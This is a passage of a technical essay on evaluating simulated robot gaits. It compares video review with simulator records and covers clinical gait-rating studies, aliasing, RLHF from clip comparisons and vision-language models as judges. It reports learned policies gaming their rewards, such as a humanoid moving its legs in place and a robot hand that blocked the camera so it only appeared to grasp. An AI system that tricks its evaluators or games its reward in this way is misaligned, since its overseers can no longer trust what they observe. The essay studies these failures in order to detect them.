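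The trial had no motion capture, so it can't show whether slow motion made the scores more accurate. It also changed two things at once, because the slow-motion group had longer to look at the movement and saw more of it. Their videos contained 240 frames for each second of walking, and the normal ones contained 30. Brodke and colleagues say that important differences can last as little as 20 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, the frames are 33 milliseconds apart, and slowing down the video does not recover the movement between them.

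Observers can disagree even when they watch in slow motion. Aroojis, Sagade and Chand combined slow-motion video with an app for measuring angles, but according to Brodke and colleagues, agreement between the two observers in that study exceeded 0.40 on only 11 items.

Measuring an angle on a paused video frame can work better than estimating it by eye. In *Reliability of Kinovea® Software and Agreement with a Three-Dimensional Motion System*, two observers measured the hip, knee and ankle angles of 50 healthy people at the moment the foot landed. Agreement between the observers was above 0.90, and their measurements were usually within 5 degrees of motion capture. However, reliability depends on the conditions. In *Reliability of Markerless 2D Video Analysis for Calculating Gait Joint Angles*, Pérez-de la Cruz, Molina-Rueda and Fernández-González (2026) filmed people outside the laboratory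 without markers on the skin. Different raters agreed moderately to well, but the same rater's measurements in separate sessions agreed poorly, especially at the hip and ankle.

The benefit of a scoring form is harder to isolate, because none of these studies had matched groups score the same clips with and without one. Wellmon (2015) reports good agreement among physiotherapists who used the Wisconsin Gait Scale, a form for assessing stroke patients, after minimal training. But agreement was mediocre in the orthopaedic study, which used an equally fixed form. A form ensures that everyone looks at the same joint in the same phase of the stride, but it can't make a small rotation visible.

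Practice with a scoring form appears to improve agreement. In a study by Duque Orozco and colleagues, raters agreed on 52 to 88 per cent of scores in their first ten videos and 64 to 97 per cent in their last ten, although the later videos may have been easier. Agreement also varied most for the least experienced raters, from 41 to 87 per cent depending on the item, compared with 66 to 91 per cent for the most experienced.

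### From patients to simulated bodies

Some of these findings should apply to a simulated humanoid, because they depend more on geometry and attention than on medicine. A developer watching from the side will probably judge its knees better than the rotation of its pelvis. Colleagues may agree that its hips look fine and still be wrong. Slow motion should help most with brief events at the feet, if the recorder captured enough frames. Gymnasium's walker produces 125 frames per simulated second, so its video can play at quarter speed and still show about 31 frames per second.

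The clinicians' knowledge of normal walking is harder to replace. Brunnekreef and colleagues could tell their raters that a healthy knee bends about 60 degrees early in the swing phase. No such reference values exist for a simulated half-cheetah, and the human values may not suit a humanoid robot.

Clinicians also know the common disorders. Rodda, Graham and colleagues classified the walks of children with spastic diplegia, a form of cerebral palsy that mainly affects the legs, by the position of the ankle, knee, hip and pelvis. The patterns include true equinus, in which the child walks with the foot pointing down, and crouch, in which the hips and knees stay bent. *Prediction of gait subtypes in children with bilateral spastic cerebral palsy* links each pattern to a different combination of impairments and compensations, so recognising the pattern helps a clinician choose a treatment. A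 humanoid robot with a learned policy may crouch too, but nobody has catalogued the causes of crouching in learned policies, which might include the reward, the robot's build or the random seed.

In *The Reliability and Validity of Assessment of Sagittal Plane Deviations in Children*, five raters sorted videos of 20 children into these patterns and could also answer "nonclassifiable". A person watching learned policies would often need that answer, because a form based on human walking has no item for a cartwheel or for a body that vibrates across the floor. Developers could write their own forms from faults they have already seen, but a new exploit might not fit any item.

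Clinicians also never have to judge whether a movement is physically possible, because the patient has just made it. Their record is therefore evidence of how well people read joint positions from a picture, but not of how well they judge whether a simulated gait is physically plausible. A developer can test the reading of joint positions much more easily than a hospital can, because the simulator has already computed every joint angle. The developer only has to fill in a form while watching some rollouts and compare the answers with the stored values.

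## What simulator records show that a video does not

A viewer can estimate joint angles from a clip, but simulators also compute many quantities that no observer could see in it. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, Gymnasium's humanoid returns 348 numbers after every command, including the angle and speed of each joint, the force of each motor and the outside forces on each part of the body. Some of these quantities are visible in a clip but too small or too brief to notice.

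### What the picture leaves out

| Quantity | What a clip shows | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | The resulting movement, if any | The motor force at each joint |
| Contact force | A foot touching the ground | The outside force on the foot |
| Sinking into the ground | Nothing, if the depth is less than a pixel | The height of the foot's lowest point |
| Energy gained from simulator error | Perhaps a jump that looks too easy | The body's energy compared with the work of its motors |
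| Events between frames | The poses before and after | The state at every physics step |

Motors can exert large torques without producing any movement. A person can stand still while pushing both feet outwards, because friction holds the feet in place. If a simulated humanoid did this, its hip motors would push against each other through the ground, but the video would show it standing still. On a real robot, the same stance would heat the motors and drain the battery.

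Small overlaps with the ground don't show up in a video when they are smaller than a pixel. If a picture 480 pixels high covers 3 metres, each pixel covers about 6 millimetres, so a foot that has sunk 2 millimetres into the floor looks the same as one resting on it.

To find energy that came from a simulator error, a developer can draw up a balance:

energy from error = gain in the body's energy − work done by the motors + losses to friction and impact

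Suppose a 40-kilogram body hops and rises 5 centimetres above its standing height. It has gained about 20 joules of potential energy (40 × 9.81 × 0.05). If its motors did only 12 joules of work and it has no springs to store energy, at least 8 joules came from errors in the simulator. A viewer would see only a small hop. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers gained speed from errors of this general kind, but a viewer could easily mistake a smaller gain for good technique.

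### A vibration that the frame rate disguises

Gymnasium's humanoid receives a command every 0.015 seconds, which is five physics steps of 0.003 seconds. (The documentation also gives the physics step as 0.001 seconds, but five of those would not add up to the 0.015 seconds it states.) If a policy reverses its command to one joint every time, a full cycle takes two commands, or 0.03 seconds, so the joint vibrates at 33.3 cycles per second.

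Now suppose that a camera takes 30 pictures per second. Between one picture and the next, the joint completes 33.3 / 30 = 1.11 cycles. The pictures cannot show the whole cycle, only the extra ninth, so the joint seems to advance by a ninth of a cycle each time. It takes nine pictures, or 0.3 seconds, to finish one apparent cycle:

apparent frequency = 33.3 − 30 = 3.3 hertz

This effect, in which too few frames make a fast movement look slow, is called aliasing. Anyone who noticed the vibration would mistake it for a gentle wobble, ten times slower than it really is.

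Most viewers would notice nothing, because the movement is so small. Joint acceleration is how fast a joint's speed changes. For a smooth back-and-forth movement at frequency f,

angle amplitude = acceleration amplitude / (2πf)²

With an acceleration amplitude of 100 radians per second squared, the joint swings by 100 / (2π × 33.3)² = 0.0023 radians, or 0.13 degrees, to either side. The tip of a limb half a metre long moves about 1 millimetre each way, a fifth of a pixel in the picture described above. The same acceleration is easy to see at lower frequencies:

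| Frequency | Swing to either side |
|---|---|
| 2 hertz | 36 degrees |
| 5 hertz | 5.8 degrees |
| 10 hertz | 1.5 degrees |
| 33.3 hertz | 0.13 degrees |

Whether a viewer can see this fault therefore depends partly on the control interval. The Farama Foundation recommends an interval between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds for users who add their own robots. At 0.1 seconds, the fastest possible reversal is 5 hertz, and a swing of nearly 6 degrees would be easy to see. At 0.01 seconds, the fastest reversal is 50 hertz, and the swing shrinks to 0.06 degrees.

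Gymnasium's own recorder takes a picture after each command, or 66.7 per simulated second, but this creates a different problem. Take an idealised joint that accelerates at A for one control interval T and at −A for the next. Once the vibration has settled, the joint begins the first interval moving backwards at speed A × T / 2 and ends it moving forwards at the same speed. Its change in position over the interval is

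−(A × T / 2) × T + ½ × A × T² = 0

The joint is therefore in the same place in every frame, and the video shows it as motionless however large A is. Friction and springs in a more realistic joint would shift the timing and let some of the movement show, but the video could still badly understate it. In the simulator's record, the joint's velocity would alternate between −0.75 and 0.75 radians per second, and anyone who plotted it would see the fault at once.

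### Policies that use extreme commands

Many real policies jump between extreme commands, though they may not reverse the command every time. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) studied bang-bang control, in which a policy can choose only the smallest or largest command for each joint. They used four training algorithms on simulated bodies that included a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The restricted policies generally did about as well as ordinary ones, which could choose any command in the range but also tended to settle on the extremes.

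Control theory offers an explanation. Suppose that at a given moment a command a, between −1 and 1, contributes b × a to the total reward, where b depends on what the body is doing. If b is positive the best command is 1, and if b is negative it is −1. A command in between is never better. If the designer also charges c × a² for large commands, the total is

b × a − c × a²

which is greatest at a = b / (2c). When c is large enough, this falls between the extremes and moderate commands become the best choice. The derivation assumes continuous time and predictable physics, so it is a guide to simulated tasks and not a proof about them.

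Gymnasium's humanoid task penalizes large commands only weakly. Commands range from −0.4 to 0.4, and using the full command at all 17 joints subtracts 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.27 points per step, while staying up earns 5.

Extreme commands do not always cause fast vibration, since a policy may hold an extreme for many intervals before switching. When it does switch quickly, the body smooths out much of the effect. In the formula for the angle amplitude, the swing shrinks with the square of the frequency. Seyde and colleagues suggest this smoothing is one reason the restricted policies coped as well as ordinary ones with noisy or delayed sensors in simulation. When smoothing keeps abrupt commands from affecting the task, it also keeps viewers from seeing their effects in a video.

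On a real machine, rapid switching also wears out parts and uses energy. When the team penalized large and abrupt commands, the commands became smaller and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust. The four-legged robot also scored worse on the original reward.

### The cost of vibration on a real drone

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of such vibration on a real drone with four rotors. The controllers had to turn the drone at the rates its pilot commanded. To measure vibration, the team split each controller's commands into frequencies and calculated

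vibration score = 2 / (n × fₛ) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

where f₁ to fₙ are the frequencies, M₁ to Mₙ are their strengths and fₛ is the number of samples per second. Fast vibration counts for more than slow movement of the same strength, so a lower score means smoother commands. These are the results of the real flights:

| Controller | Error in turning rate (degrees/s) | Average current (amps) | Vibration score (× 1,000) |
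|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight, learned | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Learned with smoothing | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Neuroflight followed the pilot about as accurately as the conventional controller but drew nearly three times as much current. The two flights might well have looked alike on video, although nobody asked viewers to compare them. Mysore and colleagues report that vibration from learned controllers of this type could overheat the motors or even make the drone impossible to fly.

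In simulation, Neuroflight's commands had a vibration score of 3.23, eleven times the conventional controller's 0.29, which was already a warning. But Neuroflight's error in turning rate was lower, at 7.30 degrees per second against 11.41, so a developer who compared only how well the drone followed the pilot's input would have chosen Neuroflight.

The team's smoothing method penalises the policy during training when successive commands differ and when it gives different commands in nearly identical situations. Compared with Neuroflight, the smoothed controllers drew 79 per cent less current but had a 79 per cent larger error, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for real flight. The smoothing may not account for the whole difference, because the smoothed controllers were also trained with a simpler reward. The smoothed controllers' figures are averages over ten training runs,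 while Neuroflight's come from its developers' best controller.

Too much smoothing can prevent movements that the task requires. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested policies that had to follow square and wavy paths. Penalising every difference between successive commands gave the least fluctuation, but the policies lost much of their ability to follow the path. The paper's alternative targets zigzags in the commands. The sequences 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 change by the same amount at each step, but only the second keeps reversing.

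Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, had a similar problem with an 80-kilogram humanoid that copies recorded human movements. With the usual training, the robot failed at some fast changes of direction, even when the team trained a policy only on the failed movements. They argue that penalties for effort and abrupt commands discourage actions that the robot can safely perform. For the policy that specialises in fast movements, they removed those penalties from the reward and encouraged smoothness separately. They kept the penalties for exceeding joint and torque limits and for letting the feet slip. A sudden turn needs sudden commands, so a high vibration score is not in itself a fault. Someone reading the record has to know what the robot was trying to do, and a video is a quick way to find out.

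### Contact forces at the feet

A video can show when a foot lands but not how hard. The average force needed to stop a foot, on top of the weight it carries, is

force = mass × landing speed / stopping time

Suppose (again with invented figures) that a foot and lower leg with a mass of 3 kilograms land at 1 metre per second. The average force is 150 newtons if they stop in 20 milliseconds and 1,500 newtons if they stop in 2 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, either landing can happen entirely between two frames, so that both clips show the foot above the ground in one frame and on it in the next.

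In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) trained Cosmo, a 25-kilogram robot film character with a 4-kilogram head and protective shells that a hard step could damage. They trained it to resemble reference movements, some recorded from people and some from an earlier controller, and added rewards for lifting its feet to a suitable height and for not stumbling.

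The team then removed these two rewards one at a time and plotted foot height and contact force. With both rewards, a step took about 12 control intervals, or 0.24 seconds, and the force was moderate and spread over a longer period. When either was removed, the steps were faster and the force rose in sharp spikes, which the team considered dangerous to the hardware. A careful viewer might have noticed the quicker steps but could not have measured the force. The comparison covers only one robot, and the text gives no figures for the forces, so it does not establish how much each reward protects the hardware.

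Another of the team's comparisons suggests that a more lifelike gait may be harder on the robot. When they raised the weight of resemblance to the reference movements in the reward from 0.4 to 0.9, the walk became closer to the references, as measured by a neural network, but the average safety score fell from 0.720 to 0.679. The evidence is weak because the drop is small compared with the spread of the scores, about 0.11 either way.

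Flores Alvarez and colleagues also argue that when a robot is supposed to copy a known movement, a developer watching it can quickly see where it departs from the reference. For example, when they trained Cosmo without a standing pose among its references, it almost jumped as it began to walk. That is easy to see in a video, but someone who logged only joint torques might have been slow to work out what had happened.

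### A humanoid that moved its legs but stayed put

Some faults are obvious in both the video and the record, even though the return conceals them. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, compared several ways of designing rewards for Gymnasium's humanoid. One reward came from Eureka, the system in which a language model writes the reward code. The team's own method, PhySA, adjusts penalties on joint movement during training and adds scores from an AI model that watches clips. After 2.6 million training steps, the results were as follows:

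| | Eureka's reward | PhySA |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 879.2 | 322.4 |
| Average length of episode | 186.2 steps (2.8 s) | 73.7 steps (1.1 s) |
| Return per step | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Joint acceleration | 1,015 | 693 |

The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward was far better as measured by return, but it had not learned to walk. The team examined versions trained for longer, to 10 million training steps, and found that the humanoids moved their legs rapidly while their bodies stayed in place. Over 150 episodes from three seeds, they finished less than 3 millimetres from where they had started. Eureka's reward did not penalise standing in place, so the policies could keep earning the bonus for staying upright.

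Most of the gap in return comes from episode length. If the PhySA humanoid had lasted 186.2 steps at its own rate of 4.37 points per step, it would have scored about 814. Fu, He and colleagues attribute the remaining difference of 0.35 points per step to the effort of walking. If they used Gymnasium's standard reward, effort can't explain all of it, because that reward deducts at most 0.27 points per step for effort. It also penalizes hard contact, which may account for some of the difference.

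A viewer would catch this fault within seconds by noticing that the legs move but the floor does not slide past. A developer could catch it just as easily from the humanoid's position, if someone saved it. By default, Gymnasium leaves the horizontal position out of the 348 readings and returns it separately, so a log of the readings alone would lack the number most useful for detecting this fault.

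Neither humanoid was competent. The one trained with PhySA moved forward, but its episodes lasted barely a second on average, long enough for a step or two. A clip that ended just before the fall would make it look much better than it was.

### When the record misleads

Simulator records and the calculations researchers base on them can contain errors. Fu, He and colleagues found that measured joint acceleration depends heavily on the simulator's timestep. When they trained new policies in MuJoCo with one physics step of 1/60 of a second per command instead of the usual five short steps, the measured joint acceleration was nearly five times higher. They attribute the increase to sharp contact forces, which several short steps average out but a single long step does not.

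They trained new policies on three seeds instead of measuring one movement twice, so some of the increase may reflect jerkier movement. They also say that the command rate stayed the same, but a step of 1/60 of a second allows at most 60 commands per simulated second, and the standard humanoid receives 66.7. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat joint accelerations from different simulators as the same measurement.

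The results also depend on the choice of rollouts and seeds. In one evaluation, PhySA's joint acceleration was 59.5 per cent lower than that of a rival method, Prompt2Policy. In another, with different seeds and a different limit on episode length, it was 37 per cent lower. When the team retrained from scratch on three seeds, the reduction was only 7.2 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

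Like a video, a log can miss events between samples. The idealised vibrating joint is in the same place after every command, so a developer who calculated its acceleration from positions saved at those moments would get zero. The saved speeds would give the correct acceleration, (0.75 + 0.75) / 0.015 = 100 radians per second squared. A log that stores one contact force per command may also miss a 2-millisecond spike.

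Sometimes the software records the wrong number. In version 4 of the humanoid task, a bug kept the penalty for hard contact at zero, according to the Farama Foundation. Users of version 3 and earlier reported that every contact force was zero with some releases of the software connecting the task to MuJoCo. Anyone relying on those figures would conclude that the humanoid touched the ground without force, but watching its feet hit the floor would be enough to raise doubts.

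### Adding measurements to the video

One way to make a video more informative is slow motion. Recording one frame per physics step would give ten frames per cycle of the 33.3-hertz vibration, enough to remove the aliasing, and playback at 30 frames per second would slow the movement elevenfold. This requires extra code, and the swing would still be only 0.13 degrees, so the developer would also need a close-up. If 480 pixels covered 30 centimetres instead of 3 metres, the tip of the half-metre limb would move between three and four pixels from one side to the other.

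A second camera can show a sideways lean or a leg hidden behind the nearer leg. It can also correct a false impression from the first camera. In one case, a simulated hand seemed to grasp an object only because it was between the object and the camera. Gymnasium lets users choose the camera and the image size.

A developer can switch on MuJoCo's contact force arrows. Each arrow shows the force only at the instant of the frame, so a short spike between frames can still go unseen. A developer could solve this by drawing the largest force since the previous frame, with a scale so that viewers can judge its size.

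Showing graphs beside the clip is probably the best way to reveal vibration. A command that jumps between −0.4 and 0.4 every 0.015 seconds fills its graph with a solid band, which a viewer can see even without noticing the joint move. A marker that moves along the graph as the clip plays would connect each force or command to what the body was doing. Viewers also need something to compare the numbers with. A current of 22.87 amps means little to most people until they learn that another controller flew the same drone on 8.07 amps.

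Video is still useful when measurements are available, because a developer can plot only the quantities that somebody thought to record, and few people would think to measure cartwheels. Peter Krcah had a precise measure of how high his creatures jumped, but he still had to watch them to discover that they were falling over.

Saving the simulator's full state lets researchers add most of these views later. The humanoid's position and speed are 47 numbers. Storing them at 8 bytes each for every physics step of a full 15-second rollout takes about 2 megabytes. Anyone with the same body model can then render the rollout again from another camera or at another speed.

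## Using human and AI ratings of clips to train or check policies

In the studies of viewer votes, people judged policies after training, so their mistakes could not affect the movement. Some training methods instead turn viewers' judgements of clips into the reward. Training then strengthens any movement that viewers rate highly, even if only because they missed a fault.

A simple model shows what this kind of selection does. Suppose that each policy's rating is its true quality plus the viewers' error, and that both vary independently on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer compares some policies and keeps the one with the highest rating:

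| Policies compared | Average rating of the winner | Part of it due to viewers' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The viewers are equally accurate in every row. As the number of policies grows, the winner gets better, but its rating increasingly overstates its quality. Reinforcement learning tries many variations, so its results are likely to resemble the lower rows. Very large errors are rare in the model, but if one kind of movement can fool viewers completely, training may settle on it.

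### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Researchers had trained simple systems on human ratings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with neural networks and more complex simulated bodies. Their method has four steps, which run side by side throughout training:

1. The policy moves the body, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from its rollouts.
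2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The program discards pairs that can't be compared.
3. The program fits a reward model to the answers. This is a neural network that predicts a reward for each moment of movement.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can.

The reward model turns its predictions into a probability that the person will prefer the first clip:

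P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, and P depends only on the difference between them. P is 50 per cent when the totals are equal, 73 per cent when the first clip's total is higher by 1, and 88 per cent when it is higher by 2. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in a similar way.

The program fits the model by adjusting the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each answer adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer. If the model gives the first clip an 88 per cent chance and the person chooses it, the penalty is 0.13. If the person chooses the other clip, the penalty is 2.13, and the network changes more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because viewers sometimes make mistakes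 even on easy pairs.

Viewers see a video, but the reward model receives the body's sensor readings and commands. The model could therefore detect a joint vibration that viewers cannot see in the clips, but their answers would not train it to penalise the vibration.

The team first tested the method on eight standard simulated tasks, hiding the real reward from the program. With about 700 human comparisons, the policies did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward, although each result with human answers came from a single training run. On Ant, a task with a four-legged body, human answers worked better than answers calculated from the real reward. The team had asked people to prefer clips in which the body stood upright, and this seems to have guided training better than the task's own reward bonus for staying upright.

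The researchers then trained behaviours for which no reward existed. The best known is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged body. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same research, compares this backflip with one trained on a reward that the team spent two hours writing by hand. That reward was the speed of backward rotation, multiplied by a factor that increased with the body's height, the effort of its joints and its backward speed. The team thought the resulting backflip much less elegant. OpenAI shows both animations but reports no vote by independent viewers.

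The policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. The 900 comparisons covered 1,800 clips, or 30 to 60 minutes of movement, so people saw roughly 1 per cent of what the policy did. The reward model scored the rest. Its errors matter as much as the viewers' errors, because the policy can drift towards movements that nobody has rated and that the model scores too highly.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human-style answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the real task, and maximising it could produce bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally went on and on. Asking for new comparisons throughout training reduces the problem, because viewers can see and reject the new behaviour.

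Clip length also affects what viewers can teach. The team found comparisons of single frames much less useful than comparisons of clips. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short one. The team therefore chose the shortest clips that did not waste the viewer's time. Short clips suit a backflip, which takes about a second, but a viewer who sees only two seconds of movement cannot tell whether the body falls afterward.

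### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI says that in some domains the method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". It reports that in one of the team's experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects instead moved between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

A policy can learn to appear to grasp an object without knowing that anyone is watching. The account does not trace how this behaviour arose, but the following sequence is likely. A video has no depth, so a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. Viewers preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, so the reward model learned to give those positions a high reward, and training produced more of them. Real grasping would also have earned a high reward, but unlike blocking the view of the object, it requires precise contact.

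The team added thick white lines to the scene, which corrected the viewers' error by helping them judge depth. OpenAI claims only to have solved "this particular problem", and it does not report how many training runs produced the false grasp or how well the hand grasped afterwards. The lines would not help viewers spot faults that don't depend on depth, such as a grip too weak to lift the object.

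Training had maximised the approval of the people checking the hand, so its movement looked right to them, unlike that of the half-cheetah on its back. More viewers watching the same clips would probably have made the same mistake. A record of the contact forces between the fingers and the object would have revealed the mistake.

### Comparing groups of clips

Watching hundreds of pairs of clips is slow and dull. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets people compare whole groups of clips. It arranges the recorded movements in a circular chart by similarity, based on the body's joint angles and positions. The user clicks on parts of the chart to fill two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Grey lines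 on the chart mark suggested comparisons for which several reward models give conflicting predictions.

The researchers used the interface to teach three behaviours that have no standard reward:

| Behaviour | Preferences | Minutes | Preferences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah stands up | 601 | 35 | 17 |
| Walker does the splits | 616 | 40 | 15 |
| Hopper does a double backflip | 1,032 | 34 | 30 |

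The original backflip took 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or more than 15 per minute, so only the double backflip was clearly faster than that minimum. One decision by the user can also produce several preferences. When a user compares a group of eight clips with a group of five, the program draws eight pairs from them and records a preference for each, so all eight labels can be right or wrong together. The team tried recording every possible pair (40 in this example), but the resulting policies often got stuck in poor local optima.

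Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both the group interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, for 21 minutes each, to teach Hopper to move to the right. They produced 86.7 per cent more preferences with groups, and 10.8 per cent of those preferences conflicted with the real reward, compared with 12.8 per cent for pairs. The policies trained on groups had an average return of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but with so few sessions, Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim the difference is statistically significant.

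Their larger claim, a 69 per cent improvement in the trained policies, comes from simulated viewers who judged each movement by its real reward plus some random error. Such an error might lead a viewer to misjudge how far Hopper travelled. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that most people would miss in the same way, such as a hand that is only in front of an object but appears to be grasping it.

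Some of the ten users found the group interface more demanding, and the researchers warn that inattentive users could add a lot of noise. Deciding which of two groups travels farther also competes for users' attention, like the counting task that made Harrison and colleagues' viewers miss changes in a moving arm.

### AI models as judges of success

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and outputs text. Developers increasingly use VLMs to rate clips because a program can send them thousands of rollouts that nobody has time to watch. Some developers use the ratings to compare policies or discard bad recordings, while others use them as a reward.

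*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well VLMs can tell whether a robot has completed a task. It uses 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of real robots and two of simulated ones. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures and 1,021 were successes. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or edited. Each model received the instruction and the recording, and had to classify the attempt as a success or failure.

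The team tested 13 models: six general-purpose VLMs, two trained for work with robots, and five built specifically to detect robot failures. They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of failures identified + share of successes identified)

A model that guesses, or that always gives the same answer, scores 0.5. One of the collections contains only failures, so the team reported the share that each model caught. These are the results for six of the models:

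| Model | Balanced accuracy, average of 13 collections | Balanced accuracy, assembly tasks | Failures caught, failure-only collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Guardian (failure detector) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 30% |
| RoboReward-8B (failure detector) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0% |
| RoboFAC-7B (failure detector) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 100% |

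RoboFAC-7B's perfect score in the last column shows why accuracy on failures means little on its own. On a collection of 30 failures and 30 successes, the model identified every failure but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures. Its developers reported 80.6 per cent accuracy on a test set in which about 80 per cent of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored about the same.

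The failure-only collection has just 30 recordings, and its results are unstable. When the team reran Gemini 3 Flash on full frames for a later experiment, its failure detection rate rose from 40 to 57 per cent, while Gemma-4-31B's rate fell from 73 to 63 per cent.

A judge with these error rates also makes policies look more alike than they are. Suppose that a VLM identifies 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures. If a policy's true success rate is s, the VLM will report

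0.77 × s + 0.23 × (1 − s) = 0.23 + 0.54 × s

Policies that succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time would appear to succeed 72 and 66 per cent. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, so the developer needs many more rollouts to be sure the gap is real.

The models did best when they could judge success from the visible movement of an object, and worst when it depended on contact. On tasks such as fitting parts into an assembly board, no model scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues also read explanations that Gemma-4-31B gave for its wrong answers, and found several kinds of error:

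- It tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, even after mentioning the right doubt. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, it asked whether the toy was inside and never settled the question.
- It reported things that were not in the video. After a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.
- It failed to combine camera views. Some grapes seemed to be between the robot's fingers from one camera but were plainly on the table in two others, and it accepted the first view.
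- It gave credit for the approach instead of the result, as when it judged that a robot had inserted a bolt after carrying it to the hole and turning it halfway.

The team inspected only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, so the list does not show how common each kind is. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong.

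All of the recordings show robot arms with simple two-fingered grippers, not walking robots, so the accuracy figures do not carry over to gaits. A fall may well be easier to detect than a loose grip because it is a large, visible movement. Contact is probably hard to judge in gaits too, because a foot resting on the ground and a foot just above it differ by a few pixels, much as a closed gripper and a nearly closed one do. The grapes case closely resembles OpenAI's false grasp, so a policy trained with a VLM as the reward might learn the same trick that fooled people. Extra cameras would not prevent this if the model did not use their footage.

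In a simulator, a program can read from the record whether a foot touched the ground or the body fell, so a developer does not need a VLM for that. A VLM's ratings would be more useful for qualities that are hard to calculate, such as whether a gait looks natural.

### Higher scores for jerkier movement

Fu, He and colleagues tested VLMs on this sort of judgement while developing PhySA, their method for training a simulated humanoid. They asked four VLMs to rate clips of it for aesthetic quality from 0 to 10, then compared the scores with joint acceleration, where high values mean jerky movement. A perfect judge of smoothness would give a correlation near −1. All four correlations were positive:

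| Model | Clips | Correlation with joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 100 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.66 |

Fu, He and colleagues suggest that the VLMs mistake large, energetic movements for confident walking and small, smooth ones for stiffness. They did not ask people to rate the same clips, so their results do not show whether people would make the same error. Human viewers in Han and colleagues' study strongly preferred the smoother controllers, but the characters they watched were following instructions, not just walking.

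The correlations also have a weakness. The clips came from two policies, one trained with PhySA's penalties on joint movement and the other with Prompt2Policy. The second moved more jerkily. If the VLMs preferred it for some other reason, such as its posture, then jerkiness and score would rise together across the whole set even if jerkiness had no effect on the score. With equal numbers of clips from each policy, and no relationship at all within either policy's clips, the correlation would be

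r = d × g / √((4 + d²) × (4 + g²))

where d is the gap between the two policies' average jerkiness and g is the gap between their average scores, each measured in standard deviations of the clips from a single policy. If both gaps were 3, r would be 0.69, slightly more than the average that the team found. They say that differences within and between the policies both contribute to the result, but do not separate them.

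The four VLMs mostly agreed on which training conditions looked better, with an average correlation of 0.76 between pairs of models, but their agreement on single clips was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was −0.008). Alpha also falls when one model gives higher scores overall than another, so the models may have ranked the clips more consistently than this suggests. Still, a developer could not rely on one VLM's score for one clip.

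The training program sent the VLM 12-frame clips to score, each lasting 0.4 seconds. Among other qualities, the VLM had to rate the symmetry of the leg swing, which requires seeing both legs swing forward. A person walking at 105 steps a minute takes 0.57 seconds per step, so the clips were too short to show both swings unless the humanoid stepped much faster than a person.

In a separate experiment, the team trained policies on eight seeds with the VLM's score but without PhySA's adjustable penalties. Joint acceleration rose by 136 per cent, and the VLM's ratings rose on every quality it was asked about, though by amounts the paper does not emphasise. The way the score entered the reward makes it doubtful that the policies learned to exploit flaws in the VLM's ratings, even though these results seem to offer stronger evidence of that.

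The program asked the VLM for a score only once every 200,000 steps. It blended each new score with earlier ones and then added the same amount to the reward at every step until the next request:

added reward per step = 0.5 × (blended score / 10 − 0.5)

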